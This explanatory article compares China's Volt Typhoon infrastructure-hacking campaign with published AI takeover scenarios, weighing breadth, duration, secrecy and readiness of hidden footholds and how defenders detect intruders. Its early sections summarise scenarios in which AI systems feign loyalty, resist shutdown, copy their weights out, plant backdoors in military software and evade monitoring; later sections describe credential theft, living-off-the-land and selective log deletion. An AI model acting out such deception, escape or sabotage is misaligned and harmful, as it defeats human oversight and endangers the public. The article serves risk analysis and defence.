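# Covert pre-positioning in critical infrastructure: what the Volt Typhoon campaign shows about AI takeover scenarios

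## What is pre-positioning, and what do AI takeover scenarios assume about it?

In computer security, pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. The intruder may leave the access unused for years, until a war, for instance, when they could use it to interrupt a service or credibly threaten to. Discussions of pre-positioning focus on critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, transport and communications systems that hospitals, armies and households depend on.

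The best-documented real case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. The group has been active since at least mid-2021, and from 2023 on investigators found it inside US utilities and other infrastructure. The Chinese government denies that the group exists, and outside observers still disagree about whether it was spying, sending a warning or preparing for sabotage.

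Hidden access of this kind also appears in scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people who built them. In some scenarios, an AI breaks into networks and waits. In others, companies and governments give the AI access themselves. These scenarios need to be separated before anyone compares them with Volt Typhoon, because a real hacking campaign is evidence about break-ins but provides little evidence about misplaced trust in a product.

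### Inside a water company

A city water company's computers fall into two groups. The IT network holds the office systems, such as email, billing and staff records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as the pumps and valves at a water company or the breakers at a power company. Companies generally try to keep the two apart, but some connection often exists because engineers want to see pump readings at their desks and suppliers want to service equipment remotely. An intruder who can read the billing manager's email has no control over the pumps. To get it, the intruder needs a route from IT into OT and enough knowledge of that particular plant to operate its equipment. "Hackers inside a water company" can mean access to the office network or control of the pumps, which is one reason such headlines are hard to interpret.

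A foothold is access to one organisation's network that the intruder can return to, such as a working account on the company's remote-access system. A stolen password that has expired is not a foothold, even if it worked once. A campaign is all the intrusions that one group carries out for one purpose, so a campaign against fifty water companies would involve at least fifty footholds.

Intruders often first get in through a flaw in an internet-facing device. A flaw they exploit before the device's maker has a fix is called a zero-day, and even a careful owner has no update to install. Zero-days are rare, but many intrusions don't need one because many owners install fixes late or never change a factory password.

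Once inside a network, some intruders install malware. Others "live off the land", which means they use valid accounts and the network's own administrative tools. Security software that looks for unfamiliar programs finds little, because the intruder's activity looks like a network manager's. An unexplained connection from abroad to a city water company's network can still expose an intruder. To hide where their traffic comes from, intruders can pass it through a relay network of hijacked routers and other devices, so that the company's records show a connection from a home router a few towns away. Volt Typhoon both lived off the land and used a relay network.

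Dwell time is the time from an intruder's entry to its discovery. If someone gets into a water company's network in March and a technician notices the following January, the dwell time is ten months. Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that have been found, so an average leaves out every foothold that is still hidden, and those may well be the longest-lived. Dwell time also doesn't measure what the intruder could have done in those ten months.

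### Spying, preparing and attacking

Intruders can use the same foothold at the water company for different purposes. In espionage, the intruder copies files, such as contracts or the plans for a new treatment works, and benefits from each one taken. An attacker uses the foothold to stop the pumps or lock the operators out of their screens, and the city knows within hours. In pre-positioning, the intruder maintains access and learns which accounts reach which machines, but leaves the pumps alone. The water runs as before, but the intruder now has the option to interfere with it.

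Spying and preparing for sabotage can look almost identical from inside a network. A map of a city's pumping stations, for example, is useful for both. Investigators have to infer the purpose from circumstances, such as which organisations an intruder picks and what it copies, and people can dispute these inferences in good faith.

An attacker might prepare years ahead because breaking in takes an unpredictable amount of time and sometimes fails, and because defenders are on alert during a crisis. Going early avoids both problems, but the longer the intruder waits, the more chances someone has to discover the intrusion. The owner may also close the foothold unknowingly by replacing a device or resetting passwords. And a foothold is hard to use twice, because once an attack stops a company's pumps, for example, the company starts looking for the cause.

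*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month fictional forecast of AI development, contains a good example of this trade-off, though with human intruders. Chinese intelligence wants to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a leading AI model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its planners think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They can steal the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk that OpenBrain's security improves so much that they can no longer steal it.

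In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait for OpenBrain's next model and steal its weights in February 2027. The scenario assumes that Chinese intelligence has by then had ways into OpenBrain for years and has used them for small thefts of research secrets, which are far easier to get away with than stealing weights. The active part of the weight theft takes less than two hours, and a monitoring system detects the unusual transfer. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it waited too long and had not put the effort into infiltrating the right places. The US president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese AI project, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage because the Chinese have already cut the project's external connections.

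The goal in that story is theft, so it counts as espionage by the definitions above. The reasoning about when to use hidden access largely applies to sabotage too. An actor can preserve its access by using it quietly but loses it through heavy use, and an actor who starts late may find no way in.

### Scenarios in which people hand over the access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an early and influential description of how an AI takeover might unfold. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for a reading group on the book, condenses his sequence to four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if need be, escaping from human control. Fourth,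 it carries out the plan in the open. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the same chapter, explains that the AI hides its intentions because programmers who learned of them might shut it down. The AI stops hiding once it is so capable that it no longer needs to.

Bostrom's "covert preparation" phase differs from pre-positioning because it requires the AI to conceal only its intention. The AI may also conceal footholds in power and water networks, but the sequence doesn't depend on them, and Bostrom draws his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt". He also assumes an actor unlike any state, because the "superpowers" he discusses, such as economic productivity, count as super only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

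The difference between hidden intentions and hidden access is easy to see at the water company. A burglar with a copied key has hidden access. A maintenance contractor who plans to wreck the pumps has a badge, a login and a parking space, and everyone knows about all of them; only the plan is secret. Pre-positioning, in the sense that applies to Volt Typhoon, is the burglar's method. (The comparison isn't perfect, since an intruder who lives off the land is in effect a burglar wearing the contractor's badge. The company still never issued it to them.)

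*AI 2027* has two endings, and the one that ends in takeover resembles the contractor's story, but at national scale. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its developers didn't intend. It doesn't try to break out of its data centre because it has no reason to. As long as it appears loyal, the company keeps giving it more responsibility, including the company's own cybersecurity and the design of its successor. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a joint committee of company and government representatives reviews the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using it.

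The successor, Agent-5, advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons with AI, so they deploy Agent-5 in their own systems faster. Later the American and Chinese AIs jointly design their replacement, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as the guarantor of a peace treaty. Consensus-1 secretly serves the goals of the AIs that made it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones. It doesn't need to sabotage a power grid because it already controls the robots and factories.

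AI 2027 also gives a reason why an AI in this position would avoid break-ins. By late 2027 Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off if they tried. It therefore works through existing institutions and acts illicitly only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. This is a serious point for any theory of AI pre-positioning, because each foothold that a trusted AI hides in a water company is evidence that someone could find, and the AI could then lose everything that people would otherwise have given it freely.

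*AI 2027* raises the possibility of an AI hacking into systems and keeping hidden access. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an earlier model, Agent-2, could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it ever escaped. The test does not show whether the model would be inclined to do this. *AI 2027* also says that how effective the model would be "as weeks roll by" is unknown and in doubt, so it does not assume that such access would last. The only long-lived hidden access that the story treats as fact is the Chinese state's, inside OpenBrain.

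None of this makes the handover version likely. Kokotajlo and his co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they still compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. A scenario can only show which assumptions a detailed takeover story needs, and theirs doesn't need hacked infrastructure.

### Scenarios in which the AI hacks its way in

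AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) starts from the case in which people stop giving an AI permission. The scenario makes two main changes to the group's earlier *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, and Agent-4 resists when its makers move to shut it down. In the less grim ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 lets them shut it down. Commenting on the newer scenario, Kokotajlo concedes that this was a flaw and that a system that capable would probably find some way to fight.

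The new scenario combines the two routes at nearly every step. In September 2027 Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may soon discover its real goals. It uses its existing role in the company's security to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed, then covers the tracks. In China it allies with the leading Chinese model. Before the Chinese developers freeze it in turn, it copies its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world. On 5 November it has its weights posted on every public platform it can reach, and it writes to political leaders in several dozen countries to offer its services.

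More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections that the United States proposes and begin to use Agent-4, at first for low-stakes tasks. Many then put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where governments withhold such control, Agent-4 hacks into whatever military software it can and plants backdoors, which are hidden ways to get back in. The scenario's summary describes control gained "both via willing handover and covert hacking".

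Those backdoors are pre-positioning in the strict sense because they are hidden, kept for later, and meant for disruption. They differ from the Volt Typhoon case in two important ways. First, they target weapons. Civilian infrastructure comes up only in passing, when Agent-4 reckons that running on national data centres would give it access to critical infrastructure, "via hacking if necessary". Second, they were planted very recently when they come into play. Agent-4 publishes its weights on 5 November, and the crisis begins on 4 December, when an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

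The access also falls short of what a takeover would need. Neither Agent-4 nor its Chinese partner gets into any country's nuclear command system. The two AIs put their chance of taking over at 10%, and much of that depends on setting humans against one another. Waiting would let them gain more access, but the United States has far more computing power and would soon build an AI more capable than either. They therefore reveal their position to the most capable American AI and offer to leave Earth alone. In the resulting deal, the two get three-quarters of the rest of the universe between them.

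The 10% deserves little weight as a number, since a writer assigned it to fictional characters. It is more interesting that people who take AI takeover very seriously wrote a story with widespread hacking and concluded that the hacking would give the AIs leverage but probably not victory. Their AIs also had help that Volt Typhoon lacked, from governments that had invited them in.

In the scenario, the United States also asks for periodic inspections of large data centres abroad, where auditors would search for a "fingerprint" that identifies Agent-4 while it runs. AI Futures Project says this is highly uncertain, because a capable model might be able to disguise itself, and inspectors would then need something more intrusive.

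### How long an AI would wait

Volt Typhoon alarmed people partly because it seemed so patient. The AI scenarios disagree about whether patience would be needed at all.

The second part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents a single extinction scenario. It opens with a company called Galvanic finishing the training of a reasoning model called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They write that Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped straight to superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible. That version would skip the phase in which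 Sable expands its reach, so Sable would not need lasting footholds, and evidence about how long hackers can stay hidden in a power company would have no bearing on such a takeover.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, by contrast, argues that writing on AI risk concentrates on sudden catastrophe and overlooks what an entity that doesn't die could gain from long-term strategy. It argues that evolutionary biologists and behavioural economists often treat patience as a mark of intelligence, so a sufficiently advanced AI might well prefer a restrained and covert approach.

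That argument is weaker for footholds, because an AI's willingness to wait for decades doesn't ensure that its access will last that long. A water company buys new firewalls, changes suppliers and lets staff go on a schedule the intruder doesn't control, and any of these changes could cut off its access. The intruder would have to keep renewing its way in, and it could make a mistake each time. Patience would be more useful with access that people had granted, since nobody would be trying to remove it.

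How long an AI waits also depends on whether it has rivals. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 can wait unusually long by human standards before it turns on people, because no other AI is left to compete with it and its power grows every month. In the 2026 scenario, a competitor is catching up, and the AIs have to move within weeks. The AI that waits has access that people gave it, while the AIs that hack are in a hurry. Neither scenario includes an AI that breaks into power and water networks and then waits there for years. Such an AI could still exist, but the case for worrying about it needs a separate argument, because *AI 2027* doesn't describe one.

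### Four claims about hidden footholds

Suppose an AI breaks into infrastructure networks, keeps its access, and uses it at a moment it chooses to cripple a country's ability to respond. Four things must then be true of its footholds. These conditions follow from applying the hacking route to power and water, though none of the texts above states all four in this form.

The first requirement is breadth, meaning footholds in many sectors. If an attacker stops the water pumps in one city, neighbouring cities and the national government can help. A takeover requires disrupting those helpers too, so electricity, communications and transport must fail along with water in many places. To judge Volt Typhoon's breadth, we need to know how many organisations the group entered, in which sectors, and how many of those intrusions investigators confirmed rather than estimated.

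Duration means that the footholds last for months or years. A scenario in which an AI can break into everything within a week needs almost no duration. If the AI has to gain access piece by piece, its earliest footholds must survive until the last ones are in place, and all of them must then survive until it uses them. Dwell times from the Volt Typhoon campaign are direct evidence of how long footholds can last, but they cover only the intrusions that were discovered.

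Secrecy is a demanding condition because the whole set of footholds has to stay hidden. A single foothold can escape notice through luck or one company's poor records, but several hundred footholds involve several hundred owners, any of whom may discover one after hiring a better technician or changing a supplier. If the owner of one water company finds an intruder and removes it without telling anyone, the other footholds may be unaffected. If every other utility can use the traces found there to search its own systems, one discovery can begin to expose the rest. Volt Typhoon is informative here because the search continued after the first public warnings came out in 2023.

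Readiness means that the footholds work when the intruder needs them. At the water company, the intruder would have to get from the billing server to the pumps. An intruder may hold an IT foothold for years without finding a way into OT, or may reach OT but not know the plant well enough to do lasting harm before the operators switch to manual control. Access can also stop working over time, and the intruder finds out only by checking. Volt Typhoon's readiness depends on how far into OT the group got and whether its access there could have caused physical damage.

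The four conflict with one another. Each added foothold, and each extra month it stays in place, gives people more chances to notice the intrusion. Readiness also increases the risk of detection, because an intruder who wants to be sure that a foothold still works has to go back and test it, which leaves traces. A campaign could do well on any one of the four and still fail. An intruder might get into many systems but soon lose access to them, or might keep a foothold secret for five years by never touching it, then find that it leads to a server the company has since thrown away.

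How fully each claim must hold also depends on what the access is for. An AI that wants to disable a country's defences outright needs all four claims to hold to a high degree. One that wants only a few days of confusion could still cause it after losing half its footholds. An AI that means to bargain, like the pair in the 2026 scenario, has to deliberately give up some secrecy, because a threat works only if its target knows about it.

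## How did Volt Typhoon enter networks and stay unnoticed?

Volt Typhoon typically broke in once, through an internet-connected device, and from then on logged in with real accounts. The fullest public description is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and partner agencies in the United States and four allied countries.

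The advisory draws on the US agencies' own investigations at organisations the group had entered. The agencies found that the group adapted its methods to each victim but usually followed the same steps in the same order, though this pattern comes only from detected intrusions.

### Getting in

Before entering a network, Volt Typhoon's operators study its layout and security, how its users normally behave and who runs the organisation's IT. They learn some of this from web searches and the organisation's own website, and some from search engines that list devices exposed to the internet. At a water company, they might learn the make of the firewall and the name of the network manager. Knowing how staff normally behave helps the operators pass for employees once they are inside.

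The group then usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router, a firewall or a VPN (virtual private network) server, which lets staff connect from home. CISA describes the group as adept at finding zero-days, but it often uses publicly available attack code for known flaws. In one confirmed case, it probably entered through a firewall that the owner hadn't updated. These devices have to accept outside connections and tend to be poorly monitored. CISA (2024) notes in *Identifying and Mitigating Living off the Land Techniques*, a guide published alongside the advisory, that routers and similar equipment rarely come with advanced logging.

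The group may lose access through a hacked firewall at any time if the owner updates or replaces it, so it looks for an administrator's username and password. Sometimes these are on the device itself, and one victim's firewall stored the login for an account that controlled the victim's whole Windows network. Microsoft (2023), which disclosed the campaign that May, also found operators taking the account that a firewall used on the internal network and trying it on other machines. If no such account is available, the group exploits further flaws to give itself more privileges. It then often connects through the victim's own VPN, so its traffic resembles that of an employee working from home.

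With an administrator's password, the intruder can move to the domain controller, the server that holds the accounts on a Windows network and checks each sign-in. There the intruder copies the account database. Windows includes a way to do this because administrators sometimes need a copy to set up another server.

The database contains hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords that can't be directly reversed. An intruder can take the copy to its own computers, scramble guessed passwords in the same way and look for matches. The victim sees no run of failed logins because the guessing happens elsewhere. The agencies think Volt Typhoon probably does this, though they don't claim to have observed it.

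The intruder can now sign in as almost anyone at the company. The stolen accounts still work if the owner updates or even discards the firewall, and Microsoft points out that the intruder could use them to get back in after losing access. This makes the theft especially important for pre-positioning, since it can give the intruder hundreds of ways to return.

### Staying in

After that, the operators explore the network, often looking for routes to control systems, but CISA and its partners saw little other activity. The agencies took this as a sign that the group wanted to keep its access rather than exploit it immediately. Some footholds lasted at least five years.

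Stolen passwords go out of date as staff change them or leave, so the group comes back for new ones. In one intrusion it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers within four years. In another it took the database twice in nine months, and at a third victim a security company saw it steal credentials at regular intervals. If the group copied the database only once from each server in the four-year case, the most conspicuous part of the operation happened only three times. A defender would have had few chances to detect the copying as it happened, although each chance came on one of the most sensitive servers on the network, where a careful owner watches for it.

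The group also watched the people who could remove it. At one victim, operators connected to a network administrator's computer and tried to copy its browsing history. The first attempt failed, but they then opened a compressed file that presumably contained the browser data. About four months later they returned for the same person's saved passwords and the key that protected them. The agencies think the group used browser data to target administrators' personal email, where it could look for planned network changes that might cut off its access.

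### Why ordinary security tools missed it

An intruder who lives off the land, using tools already built into the system, brings in few unfamiliar programs for security software to catch. Default log settings also record less of what these tools do, as the NSA and its partners explained in a May 2023 advisory.

Alarms on the tools themselves are of limited use. A rule that flagged anyone who listed user accounts or checked which programs were running would mostly flag the water company's own network manager, and the NSA warns defenders not to assume that matching activity is malicious. Some companies instead exempt administrative tools from monitoring altogether. CISA found that companies often made these exemptions too broad, because administrators needed the tools for their work and worried that security software would block them.

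Using valid accounts also weakens the usual tests for a stolen password. Defenders can look for sign-ins at unusual hours, but CISA says the operators may have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's working hours in some intrusions. Defenders can also look for sign-ins from implausible places, but the group's relay network often made its connections appear to come from the victim's own area.

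The group also deleted evidence selectively. Wiping a whole log would be risky, since owners rarely do it and Windows records the wipe. Removing particular entries and files attracts less attention, but doesn't always work. At one victim, investigators learned that a file of system information had been deleted because the disk's index still held a record of it.

Volt Typhoon used little malware, but it did use some. According to CISA's later fact sheet for executives, the group doesn't rely on malware to keep its access. At one victim, however, investigators found that the group had installed a program on two servers to carry hidden connections and disguised it with harmless-looking file names. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (October 2026) also reported custom malware from a group whose infrastructure overlaps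 considerably with Volt Typhoon's.

CISA's red teams provide independent evidence that living off the land works. They test networks by attacking them, at federal agencies and at other organisations that ask for it. The teams often use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques, and CISA says that defenders rarely detect them. They also showed that an attacker could take over all of an organisation's accounts with "little to no investment in tooling". CISA gives no detection rate, and the networks it tests aren't a random sample. Still, the testers got similar results to Volt Typhoon with public methods, which suggests that the campaign's success didn't depend on secret technology.

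### What detection requires

Since the tools and accounts are genuine, defenders have to look for unusual behavior. This requires a baseline, which is a record of normal network activity. For an administrator, it would include which tools the person uses, when, and on which machines. The water company might then notice that the network manager's account had connected to a server the manager never uses, even though the login came during working hours with the correct password.

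*Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, a joint guide that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in 2024, uses Volt Typhoon as its case study. It concludes that the group's behaviour would look abnormal compared with an organisation's usual activity, and that defenders could write rules to detect it. That is encouraging, but the conclusion is easier to reach after investigators have worked out what the behaviour was. CISA is more cautious, saying that no method is foolproof and that even organisations with good practices struggle to tell this activity from legitimate work.

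The baseline also has to come from records the intruder can't edit. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete entries about their activity from its log, but those entries survive if the server immediately sends copies to a separate, well-protected machine. CISA recommends storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A company that discovers an intruder also needs old logs to work out how it got in and what else it reached. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover and that standard retention periods are often too short. Even 18 months of logs would not cover the start of a four-year intrusion. A Windows log that records database operations tends to last longer than the security log. CISA advises defenders to search it because it can show that somebody copied the account database.

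Finally, although software can compare millions of entries with the baseline, a person who knows the organisation usually has to judge the doubtful ones. An unusual login may come from an intruder or from a technician covering for a sick colleague. CISA's testers often found that security staff worked separately from the IT staff who could have told them what was normal. In large organisations, investigations could take several months, and intruders used that time to extend their access.

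The advice has changed little since 2024. In April 2026, agencies were still recommending a baseline of normal network activity and better log storage, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*.

### Why small utilities often can't do this

According to CISA, some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important locations. A small water company that supplies a military base could be as useful to an intruder as a large one, and would probably be easier to break into.

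A small company probably runs its equipment on the default settings, which often record too little to expose an intruder who lives off the land. Some suppliers charge extra for detailed logs, even though CISA says that certain malicious activity appears only in those logs. Storage also costs money, and many systems overwrite their oldest logs when they run out of space. The controllers that run pumps are even harder to monitor. Most have little memory or processing power, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that heavy logging could therefore interfere with their operation. The owner may need separate sensors to monitor their traffic instead.

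Staffing may be the bigger problem. The Australian guide is written for medium to large organisations, and CISA tells smaller ones without a security team to hire an outside service. CISA also offers free software for collecting logs. But an outside analyst or the software could miss a suspicious login from the account of a network manager who is on holiday, because neither automatically has staff schedules.

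Removing an intruder is also difficult for a small company. CISA tells victims to assume that the group has taken over all their accounts. It advises them to disconnect the office network from the internet, if this won't interrupt essential services, then reset every user's password and check network devices for altered settings. A company with two IT staff would have to do this while keeping the water running. The agencies don't say how many utilities lack adequate logs or staff.

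### How much work it took

Volt Typhoon used inexpensive tools, and its operators did much of the work by hand. Microsoft describes "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning that operators typed commands themselves instead of leaving a program to run. Some commands looked experimental because the operators changed them and tried again several times.

Investigators also found traces of this manual work. On one system, somebody misspelled the name of a common Windows tool in a command that would have returned an error. CISA says this could be a typing mistake. Somebody also opened the help page for the command that deletes files. Neither detail proves much alone, since scripts contain typos too, but both fit Microsoft's description of people working their way through an unfamiliar network.

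The work done on one target was also hard to reuse on another. The operators studied each organisation and its staff in advance and adapted their methods to what they found. At one water utility they moved through four servers over nine months, though nobody outside the group knows how much of that time they spent waiting. Once inside a network, they had to keep working to maintain their access and learn about the system. To keep access to fifty water companies this way, the group would have to study fifty networks and keep returning to all of them.

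Volt Typhoon kept its workload down by repeating much the same steps with each victim and using publicly available attack code instead of finding a new flaw each time. Once the group had a quiet foothold, it needed only occasional attention. Most of the work on each victim therefore probably came early, while the operators were getting in and learning their way around the network. There isn't enough public evidence to estimate how many operators were involved or how many hours they worked.

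The group seems to have remained willing to do this work. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes an interview with Michael Horka, who tracks the group at the American telecommunications company Lumen and considers the hackers highly motivated and ready to invest in their operations. But the labour per victim may since have fallen. Lumen's researchers found that the group later turned to the systems that manage whole networks. Help Net Security reports that this spared the group much of the step-by-step movement from server to server.

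## How many organisations and sectors did it reach?

Nobody outside the group knows how many networks Volt Typhoon entered. The published figures range from about two dozen organisations to several hundred, partly because they measure different things. The sectors are better established. By February 2024, US agencies had confirmed intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water.

### What counts as a victim

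A count of hacking victims can include organisations that were scanned, targeted, compromised or warned. In a scan, a hijacked router might check whether a water company's firewall has a known flaw, and it may check thousands of other companies the same day. The company becomes a target if an operator then tries to break in, and it is compromised only if the attempt succeeds. Even then, the intruder may get no further than the office network. Some counts instead record notifications, which are warnings that can follow either a failed attempt or a break-in.

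In August 2026, the US Justice Department listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the victims of QTFY, another Chinese state-sponsored group. Two days later, it changed "victims" to "targets". According to Hindustan Times' *US revises China-linked hacking claims, says agencies were only targets*, the hackers had targeted every agency on the list but compromised only some. Their attempt to hack NASA failed because NASA had patched the software.

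Reports on Volt Typhoon can be just as hard to interpret. Dragos, an industrial security company that tracks a closely matching group as Voltzite, found in January 2024 that the group had gone after the mapping system of a large US city's emergency services. CyberScoop reported that the group had targeted the system, which helps to dispatch police and ambulances, while Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity* reported that Dragos had evidence of a compromise. Someone who read only one of these articles could easily misclassify the city as only targeted or as compromised.

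### Which sectors

Microsoft's first report, in May 2023, named nine sectors with affected organisations. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists them as communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, maritime, government, information technology and education. Some news reports, such as TRT World's, listed only eight because they left out government. The list doesn't show how many organisations the group entered in each sector, and one would have been enough for a sector to be included.

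The February 2024 advisory lists fewer sectors but has stronger evidence. CISA and its partners based it mainly on their work at victim organisations in four sectors: communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. In the accompanying announcement, the agencies said they had confirmed compromises in all four, in the United States and its territories, but they didn't give a number for any sector.

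In October 2026, Lumen's research arm, Black Lotus Labs, described a wider range of victims. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) lists telecommunications companies, government bodies, defence contractors, universities, IT firms, and organisations in water, energy, transport, maritime, rail, aviation and emergency services. The list is longer than CISA's partly because it lists maritime, rail and aviation separately from transport.

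Utilities were probably a minority of these victims. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) relays a report by the news site Nextgov that most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties. The Nextgov article, DiMolfetta's *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026), also cites unnamed sources who say the activity has affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

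### How many organisations

The lowest count comes from US and industry officials, who told The Washington Post in December 2023 that the hackers had got into about two dozen critical organisations over the previous year. These included a Hawaiian water company, a large West Coast port and at least one oil and gas pipeline.

A month earlier, the FBI had given a much higher figure to Nick Lawler, who runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. CBS News reports that agents told him Chinese hackers had breached his network and that Littleton was one of 200. The figure reached the public through this one manager's account of what the FBI told him. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for community-owned utilities, describes the 200 as about 200 "critical infrastructure entities", while Lawler says "200 utilities" in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*.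 The broader wording seems more likely, since investigators were also finding the group in ports and telecommunications companies.

It isn't clear why one count is eight times the other. The Post's sources may have counted only the most important organisations, or the FBI may have included some where it had seen only an attempted intrusion. The figure of 200 is easy to confuse with the count for Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group known for breaching telecommunications companies. That group's campaign affected roughly 200 US organisations, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*.

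US officials have avoided giving a total. In May 2024, Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, said that any number "is likely an underestimate" (The Record, *Any number given of Volt Typhoon victims 'likely an underestimate,' CISA says*). That week, his colleague Andrew Scott said that only China knew the answer (Defense One, *China's Volt Typhoon campaign is metastasizing*, 2024).

The largest count comes from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, which Kapko reports has notified hundreds of victims since it first saw Silent Train, a constantly changing relay network, in late 2023. The hackers probably did more than scan these victims, because Help Net Security reports that the group used other infrastructure for reconnaissance and kept Silent Train for breaking in and working inside victims' networks. Some of the attempts may still have failed. In the Salt Typhoon case, the FBI notified organisations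 in which the hackers had merely shown interest. Lumen's figure is good evidence of hundreds of serious attempts, many of which probably succeeded.

There is no public count of the organisations that Volt Typhoon scanned. ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet* gives a figure of 1,500, but that is the number of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups use for scanning. Dragos has reported, without giving an exact number, that the group surveyed several US electric companies.

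There is also no count of victims where the group reached OT. US officials told the Post in 2023 that none of the intrusions had affected industrial control systems. By early 2026, Dragos had reported that the group interacted directly with devices connected to OT networks during 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. It didn't say at how many sites.

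| Date | Source | Category | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft, in Bamber and Shelley | Compromised | Sectors with affected organisations | 9 |
| November 2023 | FBI, in American Public Power Association | Compromised | Critical infrastructure organisations described as victims | About 200 |
| December 2023 | Officials, in The Washington Post | Compromised | Critical organisations entered in the past year | About two dozen |
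| December 2023 | Officials, in The Washington Post | Reached in OT | Intrusions that affected industrial control systems | None |
| February 2024 | TSA | Compromised | Sectors named as confirmed | 4 |
| February 2024 | Dragos, in Dark Reading | Scanned or surveyed | US electric companies | Several |
| May 2024 | CISA, in The Record | Compromised | All victims | No figure; any number "likely an underestimate" |
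| Early 2026 | Dragos, in The Record | Reached in OT | Sites where the group interacted with OT-connected devices | No figure |
| June 2026 | Lumen, in ITPro | Scanning equipment | Hijacked devices, not victims | 1,500 |
| October 2026 | Lumen, in Kapko | Notified | Victims warned since late 2023 | Hundreds |

### Where they were, and how large

The first public reports concentrated on Guam, the US territory closest to the Taiwan Strait. Hawaii, home of the US Pacific Fleet, came up repeatedly from 2023 on. In Lumen's 2026 findings, the most frequently targeted states were Hawaii, California and Texas, which all have major military bases, defence contractors and logistics networks. California and Texas are also the two most populous states, so they would probably rank high in any list of hacking victims. Hawaii has far fewer people, so its place in the top three is stronger evidence of a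 military focus.

In Texas, investigators found the group at the Port of Houston in 2021. The security company Recorded Future also saw attempts in August 2023 to connect to websites of the state's electricity grid operator and its utility regulator, but the Post found no evidence that the hackers got in.

The campaign also extended beyond the United States. The Post's sources said the hackers had entered several foreign organisations, including electric utilities, and Dragos saw them target electricity transmission and distribution organisations in Africa. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said in 2026 that sites in NATO countries were also compromised. No one has published a count for any of these places.

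Many of the American victims were small. Wales said the targets were "a broad swath of small- and medium-sized companies" rather than the country's largest and most significant infrastructure. CISA's advisory noted that some served larger organisations or important locations. Eric Goldstein, another senior CISA official, told the Post that the hackers might have entered wherever they could, hoping to move from a small supplier to its more important customers.

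A senior Energy Department official worries about rural military bases that get their power from municipal utilities with one IT worker (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He was describing a weakness and did not name any base whose supplier Volt Typhoon had entered.

Littleton doesn't fit the military explanation well. The town has around 10,000 residents, and CBS News notes that it isn't a major supplier to the federal government or a military base. Lawler says in CBS News' *Years after sophisticated cyberattack on water system* that the town's utility doesn't run any of the high-voltage bulk power system. The hackers may have had a reason that nobody has discovered, or they may have got in because the utility's firewall had a zero-day vulnerability and stayed because they could.

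### Why nobody has a total

Every count depends on which victims the organisation doing the counting can detect. Lumen helps to route internet traffic, so it can spot connections that a victim misses. But it identified these victims by following one relay network, and the group was using several covert networks by 2024. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, says that its observations "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity".

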